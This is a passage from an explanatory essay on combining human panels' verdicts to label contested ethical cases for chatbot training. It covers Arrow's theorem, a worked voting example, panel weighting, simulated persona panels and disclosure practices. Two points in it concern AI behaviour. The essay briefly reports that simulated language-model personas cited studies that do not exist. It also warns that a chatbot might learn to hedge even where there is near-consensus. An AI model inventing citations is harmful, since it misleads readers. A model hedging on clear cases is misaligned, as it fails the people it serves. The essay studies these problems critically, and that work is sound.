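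That last problem would matter for a chatbot, which might learn from divided panels to hedge even on questions on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether to help a stalker find his victim. A developer should therefore include debates with near-unanimous verdicts when testing it.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the general case for training on the full distribution of labels, which estimates how people would answer much better than any one person's vote does. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), an account of a research competition, separates predicting that distribution from predicting each annotator's choice. The second task also needs a record of who gave which label. A developer that stores only "55% for tell" cannot later find out whether the same judges also favoured the daughter's privacy.

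### What social choice theory rules out

A better voting rule can't make these choices for the developer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. The field's most famous result, proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow, is a limit on rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too, and that the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

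Every practical rule therefore gives something up, and rules that give up different things can produce different results. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three options. Here are their numbers, with the options renamed as replies to the dying patient.

| Number of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tell | Withhold | Ask |
| 4 | Tell | Ask | Withhold |
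| 9 | Withhold | Ask | Tell |
| 4 | Ask | Tell | Withhold |
| 2 | Ask | Withhold | Tell |

Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, "ask" wins with 25 points, ahead of "withhold" with 24 and "tell" with 20. Instant runoff eliminates "ask" because it has the fewest first choices, and "tell" then beats "withhold" by 12 to 11.

A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the replies two at a time. "Tell" beats "withhold" by 12 to 11, "withhold" beats "ask" by 13 to 10, and "ask" beats "tell" by 15 to 8. These results form a circle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and "withhold" wins. Each of the three rules therefore picks a different reply from the same 23 judges' rankings.

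Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when there are only two answers, but someone still has to decide whether some judges' votes should count more than others. Voting theorists usually want a rule to be anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots, which rules out unequal weights. Conitzer and colleagues think AI developers might have reasons to depart from this requirement, for example if some judges are more experienced, and they leave open whether democratic norms should apply.

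Anonymity doesn't determine how to weight three panels either. The large lay panel gets most of the influence if all judges count equally, but only a third if all panels do. The developer can use social choice theory to work out what follows from each option, but still has to make a value judgment about how much weight each judge or panel should get. The votes can't settle this because they don't record how much each judge cares.

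Training can also undo the panels' decision. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which scores replies by adding up weighted features, can rank two replies in the opposite order from every annotator. This happens because one set of weights has to fit many comparisons. Even if all three panels were unanimous, the developer would still have to check that the finished chatbot gives the answer they chose.

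### Simulated panel members

Human panels are slow and expensive, so a developer might simulate some of their members. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply. The developer could then generate a large group of simulated people whose characteristics match the population's, predict each person's rating and combine the ratings.

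A philosopher's experiment suggests how sensitive such a panel can be to its membership. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) introduces ADEPT, a system in which language models play the members of an ethics committee. Six personas debated who should get a ventilator when a hospital has too few, then voted on four policies. A second debate kept four of the personas but replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser.

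Both panels voted 4–2 for the same policy, which ranks patients by their chance of survival and uses a weighted lottery to break ties. But the vote tables in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post about the experiment, show that three of the four personas who sat on both panels changed their votes. The nurse, for example, had wanted to let doctors move a ventilator to a patient with better prospects, but dropped the idea after the legal adviser described the risks.

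Changing a third of the panel altered the arguments and the coalitions but not the winner. With only one debate per panel, we can't tell how much would have changed if the original six had debated again. The blog post also says that some personas cited studies that don't exist, and that "Choice of personas drives everything", since an injustice may never come up if nobody on the panel would raise it.

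Somebody has to write the personas, so simulated panels also raise the question of composition. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions PERSONA, a dataset that simulates 1,500 users. A large number of personas doesn't help if they share their author's mistakes. For example, if the description of a family-first judge is a caricature, a thousand copies of it will repeat the same distortion in their votes.

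It is safer to base simulated members on real people's verdicts, as Jury Learning did. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a language model could predict individual annotators' labels from examples of their earlier ones. Adding up the predictions gave competitive estimates of how a whole group would divide. But the simulated panel can then include only the kinds of people who have judged debates, so it can't include teenagers if no teenager has judged one.

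Simulation is more useful for choosing which debates to send to human judges. A developer could show thousands of debates to simulated panels with different mixes of outlook, find the ones where the majority verdict depends on the mix, and send those to real panels. It should also send a random selection of the others, in case the simulated judges agree on something that would divide people.

### What to publish with a verdict

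Whichever rule a developer uses, other people can assess the verdict only if they know how it was reached. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that equal weighting, population weighting, consensus and user choice reflect different priorities. It recommends that researchers report which answers they ruled out and who made that decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends disclosing how far evaluators with different philosophical views agreed and why they differed. It also advises against forcing an average where there is no consensus.

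For a panel's verdict on a debate, the developer should publish at least the following.

- **The population.** Whom each panel was supposed to represent, and which affected people had no seat.
- **Recruitment.** How the developer found the judges, how many people it invited, how many accepted, and which quotas it set.
- **The question.** The exact wording, the answers on offer, any answers the developer excluded, and the full debate.
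- **The splits.** How each panel voted before and after the debate, broken down by outlook, with the number of judges in each group.
- **The rule.** How the developer combined the votes, who chose the rule and when, and what the result would have been under the main alternatives.

The votes from before the debate are worth reporting because they change how we read the final ones. If the affected community's panel went from 20% for "tell" to 40%, the debate persuaded many of its members, and a better debate might persuade more. If it went from 60% to 40%, the debate turned a majority for telling into a minority, and the developer should find out which argument changed their minds. The simulated group votes in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* relied on such a record, so keeping one is practical.

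Reporting votes by outlook can expose individuals when a group is small. If a panel has two family-first ethicists and the developer reports that both voted for "withhold", their colleagues may be able to identify them. The developer could combine results from several debates before publishing them, or let an outside auditor see the full record.

It should also publish the debates that produced no label. If it required 60% on every panel and reported only the verdicts that passed, readers would see the questions on which the panels agreed, but might never learn that the panels disagreed about the dying patient.
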